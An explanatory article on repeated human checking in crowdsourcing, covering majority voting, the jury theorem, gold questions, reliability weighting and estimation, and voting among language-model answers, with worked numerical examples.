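# Repeated human checking in crowdsourced work: why review and voting raise output quality, and what they cost

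## What repeated human checking is

Repeated human checking is the practice of giving the same piece of work to more than one person, so that one person's mistake does not pass straight into the result. An item is one piece of work, such as a word to read off a scanned page, a sentence to proofread or an image to label. A checker is anyone who answers the item, corrects someone else's answer or judges it. In some systems, a software model can also be a checker. Redundancy means having more than one checker work on the same item to reduce error. It matters most when the buyer cannot recognize a wrong answer without redoing the work, which is usually the case for anyone who needs thousands of labels quickly.

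### People as a step in a program

The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations. The 2011 textbook *Human Computation*, by Law and von Ahn, traces organized calculation back to 1758, when three skilled astronomers worked out the path of Halley's Comet. By 1938, a project to compute mathematical tables employed more than 450 people with no skill in mathematics. Such workers followed a computing plan, a sheet that spelled out every step. To catch errors, project leaders sometimes had two people do the same calculation independently and a third compare the results.

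In the modern version, a computer program controls the sequence of steps. Law and von Ahn define human computation as computation that people carry out. In practice, an ordinary program runs until it reaches a step that software does badly, sends that step to a person as a small question, and continues once it has the reply. One of their examples is a program that writes recipes. It shows a worker the list of cooking steps, and the worker says whether the list is complete. If the worker says no, the program requests the next step, adds the reply to the list and repeats the question.

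*Human Computation*, a survey by Quinn and Bederson published the same year under the same title, sets two conditions for human computation. The problem must be one that a computer might someday solve, and the system must direct the work. Wikipedia doesn't meet the second condition because its authors choose which articles to write. Crowdsourcing overlaps with human computation, but it uses an open call to give the public a job that an employee would have done, whereas human computation uses people in place of a computer.

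### The microtask market

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known place for a program to find people to do tasks on demand. According to IEEE Spectrum, Amazon developed the system for its own operations, to farm out work that was easy for people and hard to automate. It opened the service to outside customers in 2005. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. On such a platform, requesters submit tasks and workers complete them for a reward (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, 2018). The typical job is a microtask, such as tagging a picture or translating a short text. According to Law and von Ahn, about 90 percent of tasks on Mechanical Turk paid less than ten cents, and workers reported earning roughly two dollars an hour.

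Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that the work has moved to firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, which sell curated workforces and expert annotation. It also cites a 2023 study in which up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks. But much of the experimental evidence on redundancy predates these changes, and conditions on the platform shaped the methods.

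Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe the crowd as "large, anonymous, and transient." A requester can rarely count on getting the same worker twice, and cannot stop a bad one from opening a new account. Paying only for correct answers is impractical because the requester does not know which answers are correct, and withholding wages until they do drives workers away. Higher pay may not help either, since Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which it produced faster answers but not better ones. So most requesters buy several answers to each item, pay for all of them, right or wrong, and combine them.

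That picture is somewhat simplified. Requesters on Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay. *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, by the longtime worker Krista Pawloski in In These Times, describes requesters who denied that a worker had done the job and kept the fee, with no oversight. But this made payment depend on the requester's word rather than on whether the work was correct. Some workers also stayed for the long term. Pawloski worked on the platform full-time, and requesters could restrict tasks to a group Amazon called Master Workers. Quinn and Bederson add, from their own experience as requesters, that a small number of people produced a large proportion of the bad work, so identifying them can be worthwhile.

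### Making an answer and judging one

How a program can combine several people's answers depends on the kind of task they were given. Little, Chilton and colleagues distinguish creation tasks from decision tasks in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*. In a creation task, workers produce new content, such as a caption or a company name. Their replies can take almost any form, and the program usually cannot determine which of two captions is better. In a decision task, workers judge existing content in a form that software can count, such as a yes or no, a choice between two items, or a rating from 1 to 10. The recipe program uses both a creation task, "What is the next step?", and a decision task, "Is the recipe finished?"

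Checking work can cost more than producing it. In a 2010 experiment, Little and colleagues had workers describe photographs. For each photograph, they paid 12 cents for six descriptions, at 2 cents each, and 25 cents for five comparisons between descriptions, each with five votes at 1 cent per vote. The expense is easier to understand given a common rule of thumb that roughly 30 percent of answers to open-ended tasks are poor.

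### Three ways to check one sentence

Suppose a page of an old novel contains the sentence "She could not hear the noise from the barn." The ink has faded, and the scanning software returns "She could not bear the noise from the bam." This output is a machine draft, an automated answer that people then check, correct or vote on. The error "bam" is easy to spot because it makes no sense, but "bear" fits the sentence, so only someone who looks closely at the scan will catch it.

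In parallel checking, several checkers treat the item without seeing one another's work, and a rule combines what they return. Say that three people look at the scan and type what they see. They agree on six of the nine words and differ on the other three:

| | Fourth word | Sixth word | Ninth word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker | bear | noise | barn |
| Second checker | hear | noise | bank |
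| Third checker | hear | voice | barn |
| Majority | hear | noise | barn |

Nobody typed the whole sentence correctly, but the majority vote produces the correct sentence because the program counts votes word by word. If it had compared whole sentences, it would have found three different answers and no majority, so the choice of what counts as one item is part of the method. Little and colleagues used the same kind of rule in an experiment on heavily blurred text. They paid 5 cents for each of sixteen attempts at each passage and took the most frequent guess for every word, choosing at random when guesses tied.

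In serial checking, each checker corrects the previous checker's version. The first person gets the machine draft of a scanned line and changes "bam" to "barn," but nothing else looks odd. The second compares the line with the scan and changes "bear" to "hear." The third finds nothing to change. That last pass is still useful because, as Little and colleagues observe, a worker who leaves a word alone is implicitly voting for it. Serial checking suits writing whose separate versions a program could not merge, because there is only one current version at a time. However, the second checker might have trusted "bear" because someone had already checked the line.

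Verification requires less of the worker than typing or correcting. The checker sees the scan next to a finished sentence and says whether the sentence is acceptable. Shown the incorrect sentence "She could not bear the noise from the barn," a careful judge rejects it, while a hurried one lets it through, which is called a false acceptance. After a rejection, somebody still has to fix the sentence or type it again. Quinn and Bederson call this arrangement multilevel review, in which one set of workers does the job and a second set rates it. Typing and correcting are creation tasks, while verification is a decision task, so its results are easy to count. A requester can have three judges check the sentence and go with the majority, which amounts to parallel checking of a verdict.

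### Key and verify

Data-entry offices used repeated checking long before the web. In a method called "key and verify," one typist enters a document, a second typist enters it again, and a machine compares the two versions. The office accepts the text where the versions match and has someone check the original document where they differ. Comparing two versions reveals a disagreement but doesn't show which version is right, which is why the old computing projects also needed a third person.

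If each typist hits a wrong key once in 200 characters, and the slips are independent, both will go wrong on the same character only once in 200 × 200 = 40,000. Even then, the error stays hidden only if both hit the same wrong key. The office pays for the typing twice, plus the time to look up the roughly one character in a hundred where the copies differ. But this calculation covers only slips of the finger. If the faded "h" looks like a "b" to both typists, both will type "bear," the copies will match, and nobody will go back to the page.

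### Gold questions

A requester often wants to know how good a particular checker is, quite apart from any one answer. The usual tool is the gold question, an item with a known answer that the requester mixes in with the rest. Quinn and Bederson, who call the practice ground truth seeding, note that it picks out workers who submit junk on purpose and also those whom the instructions have simply confused. (reCAPTCHA, the web test that had people type words from scanned books, paired each unknown word with a known one for much the same reason.)

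The share of gold questions that a checker gets right is an estimate of the checker's accuracy, p, which is the probability of being right about one item. The estimate is rough when there are few gold questions. A checker who gets 18 out of 20 right has an estimated p of 0.9, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or about 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.83 or 0.97. Halving that error takes four times as many gold questions, or eighty. A trusted person has to answer each one beforehand, and the requester then pays a fee for an item that was already solved. Workers who do a small batch and leave may not do enough items to include eighty gold questions.

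### What redundancy is not

A requester can also hire more reliable workers. In Law and von Ahn's example, a doctor is likely to check whether a certain organism is a bacterium faster and more reliably than someone with no medical training. Hiring the doctor raises p, the chance that a single answer is correct, while redundancy leaves p unchanged and buys more answers, so the two compete for the same budget. Requesters who don't know the workers on a platform can screen them with entrance exams, but Karger and colleagues warn that exams add to the cost and don't guarantee that workers keep trying after they pass.

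Auditing a sample leaves most of the work unchecked. If an expert rereads 50 of 1,000 transcribed sentences and finds five wrong, the requester learns that the error rate is probably near 10 percent. The expert can correct those five, but about 95 more wrong sentences probably remain among the 950 that nobody reread. Spot checks are cheap, and Quinn and Bederson think they can be enough for a small job, but a requester who needs the other 950 sentences to be right needs someone to check them.

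Collecting many opinions on a matter of taste is the hardest case to separate from repeated checking. Asking fifty people how serene a piece of music sounds looks just like parallel checking. Law and von Ahn distinguish objective truth, which holds whatever the judges think (a biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer), from "cultural" truth, which is whatever a group of people believe in common. They suggest that mothers may be stricter than college students about which websites count as pornographic. It would be odd to call either group mistaken, and asking more mothers would only measure more precisely what mothers think. The distinction blurs because, as Karger and colleagues point out, one can define the right answer as the one most of the crowd would give, and the same mathematics then applies. Accuracy in that case means agreement with the crowd, which may not be what the requester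 wanted.

When an item has a right answer, the buyer has to decide whether a second, third or fifteenth reading of the faded "hear" is worth a few more cents. That depends on why combining several unreliable readings should produce a reliable one, and on how independent the checkers' mistakes are. The two typists who both typed "bear" already cast doubt on that independence. The decision also depends on price, since three readings cost three times as much as one, even before the buyer pays for gold questions or comparisons. And when machine drafts arrive faster than people can read them even once, a second reading of one sentence may leave another unread, so the buyer has to weigh repetition against other uses of the checkers' time.

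## Why a majority can be more reliable than its members

Suppose each of three people has a 70 percent chance of reading the faded "hear" correctly. They read it without consulting one another, and the requester accepts whatever word at least two of them type. If the only candidates are "hear" and "bear," the accepted word is right 78.4 percent of the time. The majority is more reliable than any one reader because at least two people must misread the word before the requester accepts the wrong one.

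### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general version of this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, restates his premises in modern terms. The checkers choose between two options, one of which is right whatever they think, so matters of taste are excluded. Every checker has the same accuracy, p, which is greater than one half. Their errors are independent, so one checker's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

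If each vote is independently correct with probability p, the share of correct votes settles near p as the number of votes grows. The majority of a large group is therefore almost certain to be right if p is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if p is below it. If p is exactly one half, adding votes does not make the majority more reliable.

Equal accuracy is the easiest premise to relax. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier proofs that the majority of a very large group of unequal checkers is still almost certain to be right if their average accuracy is above one half. Small groups are less predictable. If one checker has p = 0.9 and two have p = 0.55, the majority is right 74.8 percent of the time, which is above their average of 66.7 percent but well below the best checker's 90 percent. With one perfect checker and two at 0.3, the majority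 is right only 51 percent of the time, which is below even their average. A requester who knew each checker's accuracy would give the best checker's vote more weight.

Keeping checkers apart stops them from copying one another, but their judgments may still not be independent. They all look at the same smudge, for example, and shared causes like this tend to make them right or wrong on the same items. The effect can be large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judging the same items were right only 90.9 percent of the time when they were unanimous, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

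### Counting the votes

Let n be the number of checkers, with n odd. Any particular pattern in which k checkers are right and the other n − k are wrong has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because independent probabilities multiply. The number of such patterns is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Adding up all the patterns with a correct majority gives the binomial formula:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

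For three checkers at p = 0.7, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 and all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. The table gives the percentage of items that a majority gets right for several values of p.

| Votes | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 35.2 | 64.8 | 78.4 | 89.6 |
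| 5 | 31.7 | 68.3 | 83.7 | 94.2 |
| 9 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 90.1 | 98.0 |
| 11 | 24.7 | 75.3 | 92.2 | 98.8 |
| 21 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 97.4 | 99.9 |

Adding two votes to an odd number of votes changes the outcome only if the right answer was one vote behind and both new votes are right, or one vote ahead and both are wrong. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, derives the net gain in accuracy from going from n votes to n + 2, where n is odd and p is the chance that each vote is right. With m = (n + 1)/2, the gain is C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1). At p = 0.7, the second and third votes together add 8.4 percentage points, the fourth and fifth add 5.3, and the twentieth and twenty-first add only 0.6. Going from an odd number of votes to the next even number adds nothing if the program breaks ties at random, so fourteen votes give the same accuracy as thirteen.

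A bound due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding shows that when p is above one half, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²). The bound is loose, giving 19 percent for 21 votes at p = 0.7 when the true figure is 2.6 percent, but it shows roughly how error falls as votes are added. At p = 0.7 it equals exp(−0.08n), so each further checker removes about 8 percent of the remaining error, and halving the bound takes about nine more votes. Nine votes that take the bound from 40 percent to 20 prevent twenty times as many errors as nine that take it from 2 percent to 1, at the same cost.

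The bound depends on the square of the margin over one half, so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Getting the bound below 1 percent takes 58 votes at p = 0.7 (though 31 are enough to get the actual error rate below 1 percent), 231 at p = 0.6 and 922 at p = 0.55. A requester whose workers are barely better than chance may therefore gain more from clearer instructions or a sharper scan than from as many extra votes as they can afford.

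These figures are averages over all the ways a vote might go. Once the votes are in, the probability that the majority is right depends only on its lead, provided the two options were equally likely beforehand. With a lead of d votes, it is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Fourteen voters at p = 0.7 are right 93.8 percent of the time on average, but only 84.5 percent of the time when they split 8 to 6. Two voters who agree are just as likely to be right as the majority in that 8 to 6 split, because the lead is two in both cases. If a program records only the winner, the requester can't tell which votes were close and spend money on more votes there.

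### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The same arithmetic underlies an early idea in computer engineering. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures the mathematician John von Neumann gave in January 1952 and published in 1956, examines how a machine can produce dependable results when its components malfunction at random. One method is to feed the same data into several identical machines and accept the result that most of them return. If each of three machines errs independently with probability η, the majority errs with probability 3η² − 2η³. At η = 0.3, the majority is wrong 21.6 percent of the time and right 78.4 percent of the time, as calculated above.

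Von Neumann also allowed for mistakes by the component that takes the vote. If it misfires with probability ε, the final error becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), so the error is ε even if the machines are perfect. In a long calculation, where voted results feed into further rounds of voting, the error settles at roughly ε + 3ε². If the voting component fails 8 percent of the time, the final error is about 10 percent. If it fails one time in six or more, repeated voting eventually produces results no better than coin tosses.

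Most microtask requesters avoid this problem because they count identical words with a program, which hardly ever miscounts. The problem returns when the answers are free text and a person has to decide whether two differently worded translations mean the same thing. That person is then the vote-taker, and if they match answers carelessly, the result can be wrong even when all three translators are excellent.

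Von Neumann credited discussions he had in 1951 with the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann recalls in a Web of Stories interview that they considered the extreme case in which each unit works correctly with a probability of "50% plus epsilon," where epsilon is very small. They hoped to prove that connecting more and more majority-voting units would improve reliability exponentially. Von Neumann's first construction roughly tripled the number of components for every extra step in the longest chain of operations, and he judged it impractical. He then developed a design that carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and repeatedly restores the bundle's majority.

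### How many non-experts match an expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) applied the theory on Mechanical Turk. They chose five language tasks they expected ordinary people to manage, bought ten answers to each item and compared the combined answers with experts' labels.

In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and also rated how positive or negative each headline was overall. The researchers averaged the ratings instead of counting votes, but averaging cancels independent errors for much the same reason that voting does. They then measured the correlation with experts' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. Single workers scored about 0.43 and single experts about 0.60. The average of four workers reached 0.61, and the average of ten reached 0.69.

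So four non-experts matched one expert on average, but the number needed varied widely. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while overall tone took five, joy seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers scored only 0.689, below the expert's 0.711. The comparison was also between pooled workers and a single expert, and a pool of experts would have scored higher. Still, the 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total, so nine workers per headline were affordable.

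Three other tasks used ordinary majority votes. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump." With ten votes per item, the majority was right 89.7 percent of the time, close to the 91 to 96 percent agreement among experts. In another, workers judged which of two events in a text happened first, and the majority was right 94 percent of the time. The easiest task was to decide whether "president" referred to a company head, the US president or another country's leader. The vote matched the official label on all but one of 177 examples. Nine of the ten workers rejected the label on that example, and inspection showed that the experts had made a mistake.

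Snow and colleagues also trained simple emotion-detecting programs on the headline ratings. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one answer per headline, drawn from many workers, did better on average than a program trained on a single expert's answers. The researchers suggest that each expert has a consistent slant, while answers from many workers mix different slants. If so, a requester who needs training data might do well to hire many people even when buying only one answer per item.

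### Why agreement says more when answers are open

With two options and p = 0.7, two checkers are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Two wrong checkers always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. A matching pair is therefore right 0.49/0.58 of the time, or 84 percent.

If the checkers can type any word they like, and ten wrong readings are equally likely, both checkers are still wrong 9 percent of the time, but they choose the same wrong word in only a tenth of those cases. A matching pair is then right 0.49/0.499 of the time, or 98 percent. In general, if c is the probability that two wrong answers coincide, a match is right with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²c). Open answers also make matches rarer, 50 percent of pairs instead of 58, so the requester needs a third opinion more often.

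Open answers also lower the accuracy that checkers need. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) explains that with K possible answers and evenly spread errors, the most common answer tends to be right whenever p exceeds 1/K. The spread of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose there are three possible answers and checkers are right 40 percent of the time. If every mistake falls on the same wrong answer, three votes are right 35.2 percent of the time by Liu's formulas, and a very large vote is almost always wrong. If the mistakes divide equally between the two wrong answers, three votes are right 42.4 percent of the time, and a very large vote is almost always right.

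Real mistakes do cluster. People may misread a faded "h" as a "b," but few would read it as a "w." Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured c for language models by having them answer each problem eight times. In two models tested with step-by-step reasoning on and off, c ranged from about 0.10 to 0.59 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.59 to 0.77 on multiple-choice questions. The low end roughly matches the assumption of ten equally tempting errors. If two checkers at p = 0.7 gave the same answer, it would be right 90 percent of the time with c at 0.59 and 88 percent of the time with c at 0.77. These figures are rough, since c can be measured only on problems that a model gets wrong at least twice, and people's errors may cluster differently. But they suggest that open answers keep some of their advantage even when errors are far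 from evenly spread.

### Items on which most checkers are wrong

The calculations so far have used a single p for every item. In a real book, the same reader might get nearly every clean word right but misread a particular smudged word more often than not. Extra votes make the result for that word less accurate. If 40 percent of people correctly read it as "hear" and everyone else reads "bear," a single reading is right 40 percent of the time, but a majority vote of eleven readers is right only 24.7 percent of the time.

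Dietrich and Spiekermann see this as a basic tension in the theorem. Independence is believable only if we hold fixed everything that could mislead several people at once, such as the smudge, the typeface and the missing context. But in some of the situations defined this way, most people will go wrong. A checker can easily be better than chance over all items, but being better than chance on each one is a much stronger requirement.

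Suppose that 80 percent of the items have p = 0.8 and the other 20 percent have p = 0.4.

| Votes | Right on p = 0.8 items (%) | Right on p = 0.4 items (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| 11 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 84.0 |
| 21 | 99.9 | 17.4 | 83.4 |
| 51 | 100.0 | 7.4 | 81.5 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 80.4 |

At first, accuracy rises faster on the easy items than it falls on the hard ones, so overall accuracy improves. After about ten votes, the easy items have almost no room left to improve, while the hard ones are still getting worse. Liu's expression for the gain from two extra votes shows where overall accuracy peaks. The easy items add an amount proportional to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.16ᵐ, and the hard ones subtract an amount proportional to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.24ᵐ. The gain exceeds the loss while 1.5ᵐ is below 12, which holds up to m = 6, the step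 from 11 to 13 votes. Accuracy therefore peaks at 13 votes, then falls toward 80 percent, the share of items on which most checkers are right.

Making the hard items harder removes the decline. If they have p = 0.2 instead of 0.4, accuracy starts lower, at 68 percent, but climbs steadily toward 80 percent. Accuracy on such items falls almost entirely in the early votes, while accuracy on the easy items is still rising fast. The decline comes from items on which checkers are only slightly worse than chance, because a majority takes many votes to settle on the wrong answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a condition that prevents the decline, and Liu gives the same one. For every distance from one half, items with p that far above one half must be at least as common as items with p that far below it. Under that condition, more votes never lower average accuracy, though it may stay well below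 100 percent.

The average accuracy of a single vote is therefore a poor guide to how more votes will affect accuracy. Liu constructs several mixtures of items for which a single vote is 75 percent accurate on average. If checkers always get three quarters of the items right and always get the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. If they always get two thirds right and have a 25 percent chance of getting each of the others right, accuracy falls as soon as votes are added and approaches 66.7 percent. If their chance of being right is 90 percent on 70 percent of the items and 40 percent on the rest, accuracy rises to 78.9 percent at five votes and then falls toward 70 percent.

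In a pilot where five checkers answer each of a large number of gold questions, the requester can estimate the accuracy of one, three and five votes. Liu proves that, without further assumptions, such data cannot determine the accuracy of more than five votes, however many gold questions the pilot includes. A requester who plans to buy eleven votes per item would have to collect eleven on each gold question too.

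### Language models voting with themselves

Language models allow an unusually clean test of this reasoning. A program can ask the same model one question many times and accept the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. If each run uses fresh randomness, the answers to a given question are independent and have the same probability p of being correct, so only whether p is high enough on each question remains to be tested.

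Liu cites a 2024 study by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions first rose with the number of calls and then fell. Chen and colleagues traced this to a mixture of easy and hard questions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested newer models on verification. Each model had to decide whether a long research report or a record of a coding session met one stated requirement, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels. Voting helped more with the coding sessions than with the reports, but in both cases accuracy changed little after the first three to five votes. Peng and colleagues explain that extra votes average out a model's random variation but cannot correct a mistake that it makes consistently. Such mistakes occur on the items where p is below one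 half.

Voting can reduce accuracy on most of a set of hard questions without lowering the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions, with four options, 64 times. Going from one answer to a vote of 64 raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for one model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the other. Yet the vote was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for the first model and 65.7 percent for the second. The losses were mostly modest, and a few very large gains, of up to 70 percentage points on one question, outweighed them. If errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options, voting would have helped on any question that a model answered correctly more than 25 percent of the time. But the question writers made the wrong options plausible, and the models'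 answers often concentrated on one of them.

Stronger models have fewer questions on which most of their attempts are wrong. When Althoubi switched on step-by-step reasoning in the same model, the share of such questions fell from 37 percent to 14 percent on average. But wrong answers also became more alike in all ten comparisons, which by itself makes voting less useful. On the mathematics problems in the main test set, the two effects roughly canceled, and a vote among eight answers made up about a quarter of the accuracy that a single answer lacked, with or without reasoning.

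### Choosing can be easier than answering

When most people produce the wrong answer, a requester can still use the crowd if most people recognize the right answer once they see it. Sun, Dance and colleagues, in *How to Assure the Quality of Human Computation Tasks*, tested this with Chinese idioms, which are hard to translate because the literal words give little help. One idiom, literally about trying to draw a tiger and ending up with something like a dog, means attempting something beyond one's ability and failing. The crowd's answers included that meaning, several literal versions and junk such as "Who are you?"

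Only a minority of the original translations were right, so a majority vote among them would not have found the correct meaning. The researchers ran a tournament instead. The program picked two translations at random, a worker chose the better one, and the winner went into a new pool. After thirty comparisons, the new pool replaced the old one and the next round began. Good translations won more comparisons and so took up more of each new pool. The correct meaning led after three rounds and made up about 90 percent of the pool after five.

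The comparisons worked because workers were better at choosing translations than at writing them. They preferred the correct meaning to its strongest rival, a fluent literal translation, 69 percent of the time, so the premise that p exceeds one half held for this comparison even though it had failed for translating. However, the correct translation only tied with "Who are you?", probably because very few workers saw that pair. Sun and colleagues plot the progress of just one idiom, so the experiment is better evidence that a minority answer can win than that it usually will.

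Five rounds of thirty comparisons come to 150 judgments for one idiom, in addition to the thirty translations. At the penny per vote that Little and colleagues paid in their photograph experiment, the judgments would cost $1.50. In simulations based on the workers' choices, Sun and colleagues tried a cheaper method that drops a translation once it has lost a set number of comparisons. With a limit of eighteen losses, the method found the correct meaning in all six runs and needed about 106 comparisons, against 120 for four rounds of the tournament. With a limit of sixteen, it needed 94 comparisons but failed in one of the six runs.

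If most workers preferred the fluent literal translation, each round of a tournament would make the wrong answer more likely to win, just as extra votes do in the jury theorem when p is below one half. A tournament also needs at least one worker to supply the right answer. If one worker in ten knows the idiom, thirty translations will include a correct one about 96 percent of the time, but if only one in a hundred knows it, the figure drops to 26 percent.

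## How many checks to buy and how to weigh them

A requester with $100 and 1,000 sentences to check can buy 10,000 votes at a penny each, or ten per sentence. If the requester buys ten votes for every sentence and counts them equally, a clearly printed sentence takes as much of the budget as a smudged one, and a careless checker's vote counts as much as a careful one's. The requester can get better results by buying more votes for the harder sentences and giving more weight to the careful checkers. The gain depends on how much the sentences and checkers differ, and on what the requester can find out about them.

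### What one vote is worth

Suppose a sentence is as likely to be correct as incorrect before anyone looks at it, and a checker with accuracy p calls it correct. The checker gives that verdict with probability p if the sentence is correct and 1 − p if it is not, so the verdict multiplies the odds that the sentence is correct by p/(1 − p). A checker at p = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and a checker at 0.6 by only 1.5. If the checkers err independently, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

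w = ln(p/(1 − p))

with a plus sign for "correct" and a minus sign for "incorrect." If the total is above zero, the sentence is more likely correct than not. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes is right more often.

A checker's weight is 0.41 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at 0.7, 1.39 at 0.8 and 2.20 at 0.9, so it takes six checkers at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.9. Weighting helps the earlier group of one checker at 0.9 and two at 0.55, whose plain majority did worse than its best member. The two weaker checkers have weights of 0.20 each and can't overturn the strong one, so the weighted vote is right 90 percent of the time. Often, though, weighting doesn't change the result. For example, two checkers at 0.7 outweigh one at 0.8, just as they would in a plain majority. A checker at exactly 0.5 has a weight of zero, and one below 0.5 has a negative weight, because that person's "correct"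 is evidence that the sentence is wrong.

A single p can hide a judge's bias toward one answer. Suppose a judge approves 95 percent of correct sentences but also 60 percent of incorrect ones. An approval from this judge adds only ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 to the total, while a rejection subtracts ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08. A requester who knows both rates can largely ignore the approvals and still give the rejections substantial weight.

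### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Gold questions are one way to estimate these rates, but somebody has to answer them in advance. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that needs no known answers, designed to classify patients from the judgments of several clinicians. As Karger and colleagues describe it, the method estimates each checker's error rate from the current best guess at the answers, then uses those error rates to improve that guess. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation-maximization, or EM.

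In this example, Ann, Ben and Cal each judge whether ten transcribed sentences are correct. Each person has a single accuracy to keep the arithmetic short, although Dawid and Skene allowed a separate error rate for each true answer. The table groups the sentences by who disagreed with whom and shows the probability that Ann is right.

| Votes | Sentences | Ann right, first pass (%) | Ann right, final (%) |
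|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Ben alone disagrees | 2 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| Cal alone disagrees | 2 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| Ann alone disagrees | 1 | 36.0 | 72.4 |

The program starts by treating the majority's answers as correct. Ann agrees with the majority on nine sentences out of ten, and Ben and Cal on eight each, so their estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. On the sentence where Ann disagrees with the other two, Ben and Cal have a combined weight of 2.77 against her 2.20. Their answer still wins, but the program now gives it a probability of only 64 percent.

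The program then estimates the accuracies again, this time giving partial credit. Ben and Cal each get 0.64 of a correct answer for that sentence instead of a whole one, and their estimated accuracies drop to 0.76. Ann gets 0.36 instead of nothing. The lower estimates for Ben and Cal make Ann's answer more likely to be right, which lowers their estimates again. On the fourth pass, Ann's answer becomes the more likely one. The estimates settle at 0.95 for Ann and 0.72 for Ben and Cal, and the program chooses Ann's answer over the majority's.

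Ann comes out ahead only because she was the odd one out once, while Ben and Cal were each the odd one out twice. That difference is too small to trust, and in practice the method needs far more than ten items. The votes would also fit exactly as well if Ann were right 5 percent of the time, Ben and Cal were each right 28 percent of the time, and every correct answer were the opposite of the one the program chose. Starting from the majority vote steers the program away from that solution by assuming that most people are usually right. Karger and colleagues warn that EM methods are very sensitive to their starting values, which makes the quality of the result hard to predict.

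### The price of a target error rate

To work out how many answers a job needs, Karger and colleagues describe a crowd by one number, q, the average of (2p − 1)² over its checkers. Here p is a checker's chance of being right, so 2p − 1 is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. The value of q is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone is always right.

Very different crowds can have the same q. In a uniform crowd where every checker has p = 0.7, each margin is 0.4 and q is 0.16. In a mixed crowd where 16 percent of checkers are always right and the rest toss coins, q is also 0.16, but average accuracy is only 58 percent. To get the error rate below 1 percent, a plain majority needs 31 votes per item with the uniform crowd and about 200 with the mixed one. Someone who could recognize the perfect checkers in the mixed crowd would need only 23 answers per item. They would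 have to guess only when none of an item's n answers came from a perfect checker, so the error rate would be ½ × 0.84ⁿ.

Karger and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For a tolerated error rate ε, the best possible method needs a number of answers per item proportional to (1/q) × ln(1/ε), and they give a method that achieves this without knowing who the good checkers are. A plain majority can need a number proportional to (1/q²) × ln(1/ε), because the votes it needs grow with the inverse square of the average margin, which is only q in a mixed crowd. If the crowd's quality, q, halves, the best method needs twice as many answers and the majority may need four times as many. With either method, each tenfold cut in the error rate takes about as many extra answers as the one before.

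The theorem shows how the cost grows, but its bounds are too far apart to estimate an actual budget. For 1 percent error at q = 0.16, the guarantee requires about 1,060 answers per item, while the matching lower bound rules out only budgets below about 12.

Their method resembles Dawid and Skene's. The program assigns items to checkers in random batches, then repeatedly updates its estimates of each answer and each checker's reliability. It weights a person's vote on an item using only that person's answers to other items, so the vote doesn't count toward its own weight.

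### When weighting beats a plain majority

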